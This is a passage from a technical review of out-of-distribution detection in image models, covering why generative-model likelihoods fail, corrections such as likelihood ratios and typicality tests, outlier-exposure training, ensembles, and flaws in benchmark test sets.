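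Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the problem to image complexity instead. They averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks and found that the density under a CIFAR-10 model rose at each step as the images became simpler. They also compressed images from many datasets with lossless formats such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9, so PNG file size would detect unfamiliar images about as well as the model did.

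In greyscale pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, much of the simplicity comes from the empty background. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's share of black pixels and its log-likelihood under a PixelCNN++ trained on clothing. The digit images have more black pixels, and the model gave them a higher likelihood than the clothing images.

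### How a flow predicts pixels it has never seen

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined the coupling layers from which Glow and similar flows are built. Each layer splits the values into two groups, for example like the squares of a chessboard, and changes one group, $x_a$, using the other, $x_b$:

$$y = \big(x_a + t(x_b)\big)\, e^{s(x_b)}$$

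A small network computes $t$ and $s$. The layer adds the sum of its $s$ values to the image's log-density, so training pushes $s$ up. But a large $s$ also pushes $y$ away from zero, and the Gaussian density is highest at zero. The layer can combine a large $s$ with a small $y$ only if $-t(x_b)$ is a good prediction of $x_a$. If the prediction is off by 0.01 at a pixel, multiplying the error by 100 gives 1 and adds $\log 100 = 4.6$ to the log-density. If it is off by 0.2, multiplying the error by 5 already gives 1 and adds only $\log 5 = 1.6$.

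An image therefore gets a high density when its pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours, whatever it shows. A flow trained on clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits just as easily. Kirichenko and colleagues then made the task harder by hiding the top or bottom half of the image from each layer. The first layer predicted the hidden half poorly, but later layers got it almost exactly right, even for digits, because earlier layers had encoded information about the hidden half in the visible half.

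Kirichenko and colleagues showed that flows have the capacity to tell datasets apart by explicitly training a flow to give one dataset a high density and another a low one. Ordinary training never requires this, because it only raises the density of the training images. No model can raise the density of all images at once, since the total probability is fixed, but these flows were far enough from the optimum to raise it for most images with smooth surfaces and clear edges. Narrowing the small networks inside the coupling layers made this general-purpose prediction harder and improved the detection of digits.

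The explanations overlap considerably. A smooth image has predictable pixels, compresses well and often has little variation in brightness, and moving an image towards grey changes all three properties. The work on coupling layers gives the fullest explanation because it identifies a mechanism, but that mechanism is specific to flows, so it doesn't explain why PixelCNN and the VAE fail in the same way.

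### Correcting the likelihood with a second model

The background and complexity explanations both lead to a correction that compares two densities. Le Lan and Dinh showed that a ratio of densities also has the advantage of not depending on the choice of coordinates.

Ren and colleagues train a second model on copies of the training images in which they have replaced randomly chosen pixels, typically 10% to 20% of them. The replacements destroy the objects but leave much of the background intact. The score is

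$$S_{\text{ratio}}(x) = \log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{BG}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{BG}}$ is the density under the second model. If an image consists of independent background and object parts, and both models handle the background equally well, the background cancels and only the object affects the score. This raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 with clothing as ID and digits as OOD, and from 0.095 to 0.931 with CIFAR-10 and house numbers. They chose the share of replaced pixels with the help of a different set of OOD images, though they report that simulated ones can serve instead.

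Serrà and colleagues use a compressor as the second model, which requires no training. The score is $L(x) - B(x)$, where $L(x)$ is the number of bits per dimension the compressor uses and $B(x)$ is the number the trained model uses. In an invented example, a house number takes 2.5 bits with the compressor and 2.4 with the model, while a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 4.5 and 3.5. The house number has the higher density, but the photograph has the higher score, 1.0 against 0.1, because the model saves more bits on it compared with the compressor. The table gives the AUROC before and after the correction for models trained on CIFAR-10.

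| Test images | Glow | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++ | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

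The correction works best where the original failure was worst. It hardly helped PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-100, the set most like CIFAR-10. Even Glow's 0.736 overstates how well it detects unfamiliar images, because the familiar images in this comparison are the ones the model was trained on. The last row shows that new CIFAR-10 images, which a detector should accept, score lower than the training images often enough to give 0.618. The score therefore partly reflects whether the model has seen the image before.

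### Typicality

Another approach keeps the model's densities but changes the test applied to them. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 3,072 dimensions, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has values, the density is highest at the origin. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so it is close to 3,072, and the distance is close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. The standard deviation of the distance is only about 0.7, so nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units away. The density at the origin is $e^{1536}$, or roughly $10^{667}$, times the density at 55.4. Samples almost never fall near the origin, though, because the volume there is smaller than the volume between 53 and 58 units away by an even larger factor.

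Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspect that house numbers are to a CIFAR-10 model what the origin is to this Gaussian. The model gives them a high density, yet it never generates anything that looks like one. They therefore flag a batch of $M$ images if its average log-density is unusual in either direction:

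$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right| > \epsilon$$

$H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images, and $\epsilon$ comes from repeatedly drawing batches from normal images held out of training. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images, all batches of ten, and 1% of normal batches.

The need for batches is a serious limitation because, as Kirichenko and colleagues object, images in practice rarely arrive in groups that are all familiar or all unfamiliar. The test also fails when unfamiliar images have ordinary densities. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the densities of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images peaked at almost the same value as those of the faces, so no batch size would help.

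It is also unclear how much typicality explains. A more literal version of the idea converts each image to Glow's Gaussian coordinates and checks whether it lies about 55 units from the origin. This version flagged only 35% of batches of 25 house numbers, while the test on densities flagged 100%. This may be because training does not guarantee that the coordinates follow a Gaussian. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) leaves open whether the cause is typical sets or badly calibrated models.

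A variant for single images uses the length of the gradient of $\log p(x)$ with respect to the image. For the standard Gaussian, this length is the distance from the origin, so it is 0 at the densest point and about 55 for a typical sample. Viviers and colleagues combine it with the log-likelihood. They also exploit the flows' sensitivity to local detail by training a flow to model only an image's fine detail, conditioned on a blurred copy of the image. They aim to detect covariate shift, such as noise from a faulty camera, for which the image's content is irrelevant.

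### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise of many different strengths from images. A detector can add noise to a new image, use the model to remove it and compare the result with the original. The noise removes information from the image, as an autoencoder's bottleneck does, but the user can change its strength after training. The model reproduces an anomaly if the noise is too weak to hide it. Stronger noise erases the anomaly, so the model fills in something normal, but the model then also redraws the details of normal images. A 2023 detector by Graham and colleagues therefore reconstructs each image from several noise levels. Other detectors cover part of the image and measure how well the model fills the gap.

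*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several kinds of comparison. At each noise level, its method, DISC, compares the noisy image with its denoised version on measures that include individual pixels, local structure, the features of a trained network, and texture and frequency. The results form one vector, which can also help identify the kind of shift. For detection alone, an isolation forest trained only on normal images scores the vector by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the rest.

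They justify the long vector by proving that, under weak conditions, different distributions of images can produce exactly the same distribution of any single score, so no threshold can distinguish them. The proof constructs such distributions but doesn't show that they occur in practice, though the celebrity faces and CIFAR images come close to being an example. The proof also applies to DISC as a detector, because the isolation forest reduces the vector to a single number.

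With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, DISC and the maximum softmax probability both had an average AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.753 for Graham and colleagues' method and 0.842 for the Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet, DISC reached 0.740, while the best classifier-based detector reached 0.653 and energy was no better than chance at 0.506. The choice of test images contributes to this lead. Two of the five OOD sets, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, consist of images selected because they fooled a convolutional classifier, which puts classifier-based detectors at a disadvantage. ImageNet-A and the corrupted images of ImageNet-C also show known classes, so a detector meant only for new classes should accept them. DISC needs a denoising step at every noise level, so it is considerably slower than a detector that needs one pass through a classifier.

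## Training with outliers and comparing several models

Most of the detectors described so far learn only from familiar images. Some researchers have added unfamiliar images to the training set so that the network learns to respond to them differently. Others train several networks on familiar images alone and measure how much their predictions differ.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train the classifier on a second collection of images, called outliers, that should belong to none of its classes. The target for each outlier is an even split between the $K$ known classes:

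$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \log p_c(x)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where $y$ is the correct class. The second is lowest when every class has a probability of $1/K$. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the image experiments.

Suppose the outliers for a cat-dog classifier include the airplane whose logits of −3 and −7 gave "cat" a probability of 0.98. The gradient of the second term with respect to each logit is $p_c - 1/K$, which is 0.48 for cat and −0.48 for dog. A training step therefore lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit by the same amount. If training could adjust the logits directly, both would reach −5, the largest softmax probability would fall to 0.5, and the energy score would fall from −2.98 to −4.31. However, the second term depends only on the gap between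 the logits. An outlier with logits of (5, 5) already gives each class a probability of 0.5, so the gradient is zero even though the energy score is 5.69.

In their main experiments with CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Ten epochs of further training raised the average AUROC of the softmax score from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. The researchers had removed the CIFAR images from the collection, but other photographs of the same kinds of objects may have remained, so some of the "unfamiliar" test classes were probably not new to the network.

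Training with outliers can also improve a density model. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ to give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than outliers, which raised its AUROC on house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758. The model still did far worse than the classifiers.

### Which outliers to use

Training on outliers helps little if the network can recognise them by a feature that other unfamiliar images lack. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to images and used the results as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other unfamiliar images. They also trained with outliers from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce artificial images. For CIFAR-10, these raised the AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.896, and further training on real outliers raised it to 0.972.

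The variety of the training outliers matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD. Ten classes gave 78.5%, thirty gave 85.1% and fifty gave 85.3%. Using only 50,000 of the web images hardly reduced performance.

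The outliers don't have to resemble the images the detector will later encounter. For instance, training with natural photographs as outliers helped a classifier of house numbers detect emojis. Giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest images but made detection of noise slightly worse.

### Reject classes and energy margins

A reject class is an extra output for "none of the known classes", with the outliers as its training examples. Without it, the softmax must divide all of the probability among the known classes. The detection score can be one minus the probability of the reject class, or the largest probability among the known classes.

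Energy-margin training, which Liu and colleagues proposed, keeps the original classes and sets targets for the energy score instead. It adds this loss to the ordinary classification loss:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\, a - S_{\text{energy}}(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\, S_{\text{energy}}(x) - b)^2\big]$$

Here $a$ is larger than $b$. With $a = 20$ and $b = 5$, a familiar image that scores 18 adds 4 to the loss, and an outlier that scores 9 adds 16. A familiar image that scores above 20 or an outlier that scores below 5 adds nothing. Unlike outlier exposure, this loss controls the level of the logits as well as the gaps between them.

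*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) works out what each method would learn under ideal training. Let $\pi$ be the probability that an image is ID rather than one of the training outliers, and let $q$ be the probability of its most likely class if it is ID. The table applies the paper's formulas to two invented images given to a cat-dog classifier. The first is a sharp picture that may show a cat or an outlier ($\pi = 0.6$, $q = 1$), and the second is a blurred photograph that almost certainly shows a cat or a dog ($\pi = 0.9$, $q = 0.7$).

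| Method | Ideal score | Sharp image | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject class, one minus its probability | $\pi$ | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Energy margins of 20 and 5 | $b + \pi(a-b)$ | 14 | 18.5 |
| Reject class, largest known-class probability | $\pi q$ | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Outlier exposure | $\pi q + (1-\pi)/K$ | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Only outlier exposure gives the sharp image the higher score, because its score depends more on how certain the classifier is about the class. This also makes it more likely to flag ambiguous photographs of known animals. If the unfamiliar images seen after training came from the same source as the outliers, $\pi$ would be the best possible score. They usually come from elsewhere, and then relying partly on the classifier may help.

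The same analysis helps explain why density models detect outliers poorly. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that ranking images by their true density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates familiar images from uniform noise. The experiment with noisy outliers suggests that learning to recognise noise does not prepare a model well to recognise an unfamiliar object, such as a fox.

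The evidence on which method is best is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues found reject classes less competitive than outlier exposure. Using the same outliers and training schedule for both methods, Liu and colleagues found that energy margins had a lower FPR@95 than outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 (3.3% against 8.5%) and CIFAR-100 (47.6% against 58.1%). However, Bitterwolf and colleagues report that all these methods perform similarly when trained in exactly the same way. Details such as the choice of margins may therefore matter more than the method.

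### Synthesising outliers from features

*VOS*, short for virtual outlier synthesis (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), avoids collecting outliers by generating them as feature vectors rather than images. Like the Mahalanobis detector, it assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, with a covariance shared across classes. It draws 10,000 vectors from each class's distribution and keeps the least likely one as an outlier. A small additional network then learns to separate familiar features from these outliers by their energy scores.

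In high dimensions, even the least likely of 10,000 vectors is not very unusual. With 512 features, its Mahalanobis distance from the class mean is only about 12% larger than that of a typical vector. The outliers are therefore hard to distinguish from familiar features, as Du and colleagues intend, but can't represent a kind of variation absent from the training features.

Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on networks that locate and label objects in photographs. In distinguishing 20 known kinds of objects from unfamiliar ones in another dataset, VOS reached an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.837 for the plain energy score and 0.902 for outlier exposure with real images. Replacing the energy-based loss with a reject class raised the FPR@95 from 47.5% to 65.3%.

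Synthetic outliers helped less than real ones in image classification. On the six datasets that Liu and colleagues had used with CIFAR-10, VOS lowered the FPR@95 of a Wide ResNet from 33.0% to 24.9%. This is a useful improvement for a method that needs no extra images, but Liu and colleagues reached 8.5% and 3.3% with real outliers.

### Softer labels for outliers

The even split used in outlier exposure treats a school bus as equally similar to a truck and a cat. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that this discards useful information. Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (*AOE*), replaces the even split with the network's own prediction, softened by a temperature $T$ above 1 that the network learns during training. If a school bus has logits of (4, 1, 0) for truck, cat and dog, the prediction is (0.94, 0.05, 0.02). At $T = 2$, the target becomes (0.74, 0.16, 0.10), whereas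 outlier exposure would use (0.33, 0.33, 0.33).

The target changes as the network learns, and only an even split stays the same when softened. With $T$ fixed above 1, repeated training on the same outlier would therefore still lead towards an even split, but with a weaker push at each step. Wan and colleagues' theoretical case for preserving the similarities is incomplete because it gives only an upper limit on the gap between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. A lower upper limit would not show that the actual gap is smaller.

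The experiments use ResNet-18 and follow *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an extended version of the OpenOOD tests. The outliers for the CIFAR networks came from 597 classes of Tiny ImageNet that did not overlap with the test classes. For ImageNet-200, a selection of 200 ImageNet classes, the outliers came from the other 800. The table gives the FPR@95 on near-OOD and far-OOD images, averaged over several training runs. T2FNorm normalises the features during training and uses no outliers. OCL uses a reject class.

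| Method | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ordinary training | 48.2% / 31.7% | 54.8% / 58.7% | 54.8% / 35.4% |
| T2FNorm | 26.5% / 12.8% | 58.5% / 51.3% | 55.7% / 25.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 19.8% / 13.1% | 30.7% / 54.8% | 52.6% / 35.2% |
| OCL | 22.6% / 14.4% | 30.5% / 51.1% | 51.6% / 34.3% |
| AOE, joint training | 17.4% / 10.6% | 30.1% / 46.1% | 50.8% / 33.1% |

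For CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reduced the near-OOD rate by 24 percentage points but the far-OOD rate by only 4. One possible reason is that one of the two near-OOD test sets came from Tiny ImageNet, as did the training outliers. Its classes were different from those of the outliers, but its pictures were probably much the same in style.

Training with outliers helped little on ImageNet-200. AOE still accepted half of the near-OOD images, and T2FNorm, which uses no outliers, did much better on far-OOD images. The far-OOD AUROC was 0.901 for the ordinary softmax, 0.882 for outlier exposure and 0.892 for AOE, so training with outliers made far-OOD detection worse by this measure.

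AOE's largest gain over outlier exposure was 8.7 points, on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. With a Wide ResNet, the gain was only 1.3 points. Wan and colleagues also tried random soft labels, which contain no information about what an outlier resembles. These reduced the rate on ResNet-18 from 54.8% to 50.2%, about half of AOE's improvement, but gave no far-OOD gain on CIFAR-10. Similarity to the known classes may therefore explain only part of the benefit.

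### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, usually with the same architecture and training images but different random starting weights. The ensemble averages the probabilities its networks predict for a new image. The networks should make similar predictions on familiar images because they were trained to match the same labels. Their predictions may differ on unfamiliar images, which the training labels don't cover.

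Monte Carlo dropout obtains several predictions from one network. Dropout sets randomly chosen features to zero during training and enlarges the rest to compensate. It is normally off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and processes the same image repeatedly. Suppose two features contribute 4 and −2 to the gap between the cat and dog logits. Without dropout, the gap is 2 and the probability of "cat" is 0.88. If dropout removes each feature half the time and doubles those that remain, the possible gaps are 4, 8, −4 and 0. These give probabilities of 0.98, 1.00, 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.62.

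An average alone does not show whether the predictions differ. One can separate the two sources of uncertainty with entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, which measures in bits how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. For $M$ predictions $p^{(m)}$ with average $\bar p$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p^{(m)})}_{\text{shared}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p^{(m)}\,\Vert\,\bar p)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

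where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when a prediction equals the average. Researchers often call the shared part aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement epistemic uncertainty. Here are some examples with two models and two classes.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Total | Shared | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
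| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.88 bits | 0.73 bits | 0.15 bits |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both models predict (0.5, 0.5), each is uncertain and they agree. This might happen with a blurred photograph that could show either animal. When one predicts (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), each is certain, and all the uncertainty comes from their disagreement. A detector that uses the average prediction gives both cases the same score, whereas one that uses disagreement would accept the blurred photograph and flag the other image.

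The last row is the dangerous case because neither the total nor the disagreement reveals a problem when both networks confidently label a fox "dog". This can easily happen when the networks have learned the same features from the same images. Li and colleagues also object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even if the set still contains none of the unfamiliar classes. With Monte Carlo dropout, disagreement also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

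Disagreement is a poor score for networks trained with outlier exposure, and total uncertainty is a better one. If training succeeds, every network assigns equal probability to every class when given an unfamiliar image, so the disagreement is zero.

### What each method costs

Outliers take up storage and must be checked for familiar classes. If cats are a familiar class and photographs of them remain among the outliers, the loss pushes the classifier towards giving cats equal probabilities across all classes, which will probably cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues used 256 outliers for every 128 familiar images, which triples the number of images in each training step but doesn't slow down the finished network. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout need no outliers but take longer to process each new image. Du and colleagues say that the repeated passes of dropout methods require a lot of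 computation for large models and datasets.

| Method | Extra data | Extra computation | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | Outlier images | Training only | ImageNet-200: 86.4% to 85.8% |
| Reject class (OCL) | Outlier images | Training, plus one output | CIFAR-10: 95.1% to 93.8% |
| Energy margins | Outlier images | Training, including a search for margins | CIFAR-100: 76.0% to 75.4% |
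| VOS | None | Sampling during training, plus a small network | CIFAR-10: 94.8% to 94.7% |
| AOE | Outlier images | About the same as outlier exposure | ImageNet-200: 86.4% to 86.5% |
| Ensemble of $M$ networks | None | $M$ times the training, memory and passes per image | Usually improves |
| Monte Carlo dropout with $M$ passes | None | Up to $M$ times the computation per image | Depends on where dropout is added and at what rate |

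## What detectors respond to in tests

To test OOD detection, researchers pair the classifier's own dataset with a second one and count every image from the second as OOD. A detector can therefore score well by responding to any difference between the datasets, such as sharper photographs in one of them. It can also score badly because the second dataset contains objects the classifier was trained to recognize.

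*OpenOOD* (2022) provides near-OOD and far-OOD test sets for four in-distribution datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Near-OOD sets are meant to differ from the in-distribution images only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also have an obviously different style. A high AUROC on far-OOD images therefore doesn't show whether the detector responded to the new classes or to the new style.

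*OpenOOD v1.5* extended the tests to nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K and added a "full-spectrum" setting, in which known objects in an unfamiliar style count as ID. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky note that detectors did significantly worse in this setting. Even in the standard setting, a ResNet-18 trained with Wan and colleagues' method accepted half of the near-OOD images for ImageNet-200 as ID.

### Familiar objects among the unfamiliar images

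For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of twelve test sets used as OOD data for ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as ID if an object from any of the 1,000 classes appeared anywhere in it, and left out unclear cases. The table gives some of their results.

| Test set | Images with familiar objects |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
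| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy part | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard part | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the test classes overlap with the training classes, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. In other cases, a test image happens to contain an object from a training class, such as the zebra in a picture labelled "striped" or the plate beside a table knife.

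Test images that are labeled OOD but contain ID objects limit how low the measured error rate can go. If 57% of an OOD test set is really ID, a detector that flags every unfamiliar image and accepts 95% of the familiar ones will have a measured FPR@95 of 0.57 × 0.95, or 54%. With one strong detector, over 85% of the supposed misses on Species contained familiar objects.

The errors also favour weaker classifiers. In one picture, a flying fox hangs in front of oranges, an ImageNet-1K class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges confidently enough for the softmax detector to accept the image, which counted as a miss. A ResNet-50 mislabelled the picture "squirrel monkey", but with so little confidence that the detector flagged it, which counted as a success. When Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein removed the familiar images from Species, the transformer's FPR@95 fell by 25.6% with the softmax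 score and by 33.2% with the Mahalanobis distance. The contamination had therefore also hidden part of the difference between the detectors.

NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), a replacement for earlier test sets, has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Every image was checked by hand, with a transformer's five most probable classes on screen as a reminder of what to look for, and anything ambiguous was removed. Even on this cleaner set, many of the eleven detectors tested did not consistently beat the maximum softmax probability. Pretraining on larger datasets generally helped, especially for detectors that use features, though the kind of pretraining mattered a great deal.

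Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, looked for unfamiliar objects among the images that count as familiar. They started with 2,597 ImageNet-1K validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class. Two people judged each image independently, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They found 655 images of identifiable objects outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish originally labelled "electric ray". Another 962 showed a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous.

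The 655 images are very hard to detect. Rozumnyi and colleagues combined 21 detectors with eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The lowest FPR@95 that any detector achieved was 80.2% with a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 64.4% with DINOv3-7B, a large transformer. With EVA02-L, another transformer, the lowest rate on these images was 3.8 times the lowest rate on NINCO.

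The gap between ResNet-50 and DINOv3-7B may reflect training data as well as architecture, because ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet-1K, while DINOv3-7B, a transformer, was also trained on a far larger collection. The test is also harder than ordinary use because it consists of images that people had already mistaken for a known class. ImageNet's training set probably includes similar mistakes, in which case the classifiers learned to assign some of these objects to known classes.

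### New objects without a new image source

NINCO solves the problem of familiar objects, but most of its images come from collections other than ImageNet. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky argue that this can introduce a covariate shift that detectors exploit. Their own test set, ImageNet-OOD, contains 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-1K also comes from this larger collection, so its images were collected by the same procedure.

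ImageNet-OOD excludes the ImageNet-1K classes and all broader and narrower terms for them. It also excludes every kind of organism, because the hierarchy of labels is unreliable there, so results on it may not apply to a new species. These exclusions left 5,074 candidate classes. Comparing each with the 1,000 known classes would have taken over five million comparisons, but considering only the closest relatives of known classes, such as "coffee maker" for "microwave", reduced the number to 13,831.

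The table gives the average AUROC in four comparisons for nine detectors tested on 13 convolutional networks. In the first two, ImageNet-1K photographs are in-distribution (ID) and new classes are out-of-distribution (OOD). In the third, sketches of known classes are ID and ImageNet-OOD is OOD. The fourth uses the same images as the second, but the detector should also flag ImageNet-1K photographs that the classifier gets wrong. One of the detectors, Max-Cosine, uses the angle between the features and each class's weights.

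| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD | Errors and ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.869 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 | 0.831 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.380 | 0.848 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 | 0.825 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 | 0.810 |
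| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.369 | 0.657 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 | 0.659 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 | 0.550 |

ASH-B beat the softmax baseline by 0.055 on OpenImage-O, but its advantage disappeared on ImageNet-OOD, where the best detector beat the baseline by only 0.009. Compared with softmax, ViM scored pictures that resembled textures as much less familiar, and ASH-B did the same with pictures that resembled text, which may help explain the difference. ReAct's poor results may partly reflect its settings, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky took from the original work instead of tuning them for each network.

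All nine detectors had an AUROC below 0.5 in the third comparison, so a sketch of a known object usually scored lower than a photograph of a new one. The detectors also discarded many correct predictions, so the classifier's failures alone can't justify the low scores. At a threshold that flagged 75% of ImageNet-OOD, the softmax score flagged 18% of the correctly classified ImageNet-1K photographs and 41.9% of the correctly classified pictures in ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in forms such as cartoons and origami. The energy score flagged 19.3% and 61.2%, respectively.

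Sketches and cartoons might look less like the training images than new kinds of kitchen appliance do. To control for this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured the distance from each image to its nearest ImageNet-1K photograph, using features from a separate network trained on other images without labels. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance, computed each group's AUROC against ImageNet-1K, and fitted a line to each dataset's results.

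As expected, images further from the training data were easier to detect. But at similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected known objects in a new style better than new objects. For energy, the line fitted to detection performance against distance had a height with a 95% confidence interval of 0.850 to 0.874 on ImageNet-R (new styles) and 0.755 to 0.779 on ImageNet-OOD (new objects). For softmax, the two intervals overlapped. The result depends on the separate network used to measure distance, which may be less sensitive to style than the classifier is.

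### A zoomed ostrich and untrained networks

A single photograph of an ostrich illustrates the same sensitivity. A ResNet-50 classified it correctly with almost 100% confidence, and softmax, energy, ViM and ReAct all gave it a higher score than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in, the network still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, and its softmax score was still higher than those of 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images. But its energy score was higher than only 83.7% of them, its ViM score 61.6% and its ReAct score 61.4%. A harmless change can therefore have a large effect on these three scores, though one photograph can't show how often this happens.

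They also computed detection scores with five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has not learned from any images, so its scores should not distinguish in-distribution images from OOD ones, and the AUROC should be about 0.5. It was for ImageNet-OOD. However, the seven detectors they checked tended to flag heavily blurred photographs as OOD and to rate noisy photographs as more in-distribution than ordinary ones. Results were similar for other untrained convolutional networks, except with ViM on a DenseNet.

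This check shows that blur and noise affect the scores even in untrained networks. It doesn't fully explain how trained networks score images, because the untrained networks tended to score ImageNet-R as more familiar than ordinary photographs, while the trained ones did the reverse. The result on ImageNet-OOD suggests that this test set matches ImageNet-1K in simple properties such as sharpness, as it was built to do.

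### Open-set tests and training on similar outliers

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a ResNet-50 and different test sets. Under covariate shift, energy averaged an AUROC of 0.781 and softmax 0.755. On images of new classes, both averaged 0.807. Half of the new-class tests came from the ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, where around half of the images contain familiar objects. The other new-class tests used bird species, and there too the two detectors differed by less than 0.01.

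One explanation comes from comparing activations across a network's layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes, images of the other six classes produced nearly the same maximum activations as familiar images in the early layers and diverged only in later ones. Images of house numbers, which have different textures and edges, produced different activations even in the early layers.

Wang and colleagues also compared OOD detection with open-set recognition by running methods from both fields on both kinds of test. For a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the maximum logit had an average AUROC of 0.944 on six OOD datasets. Its average across four open-set tests was 0.903. Outlier exposure raised these figures to 0.986 and 0.936.

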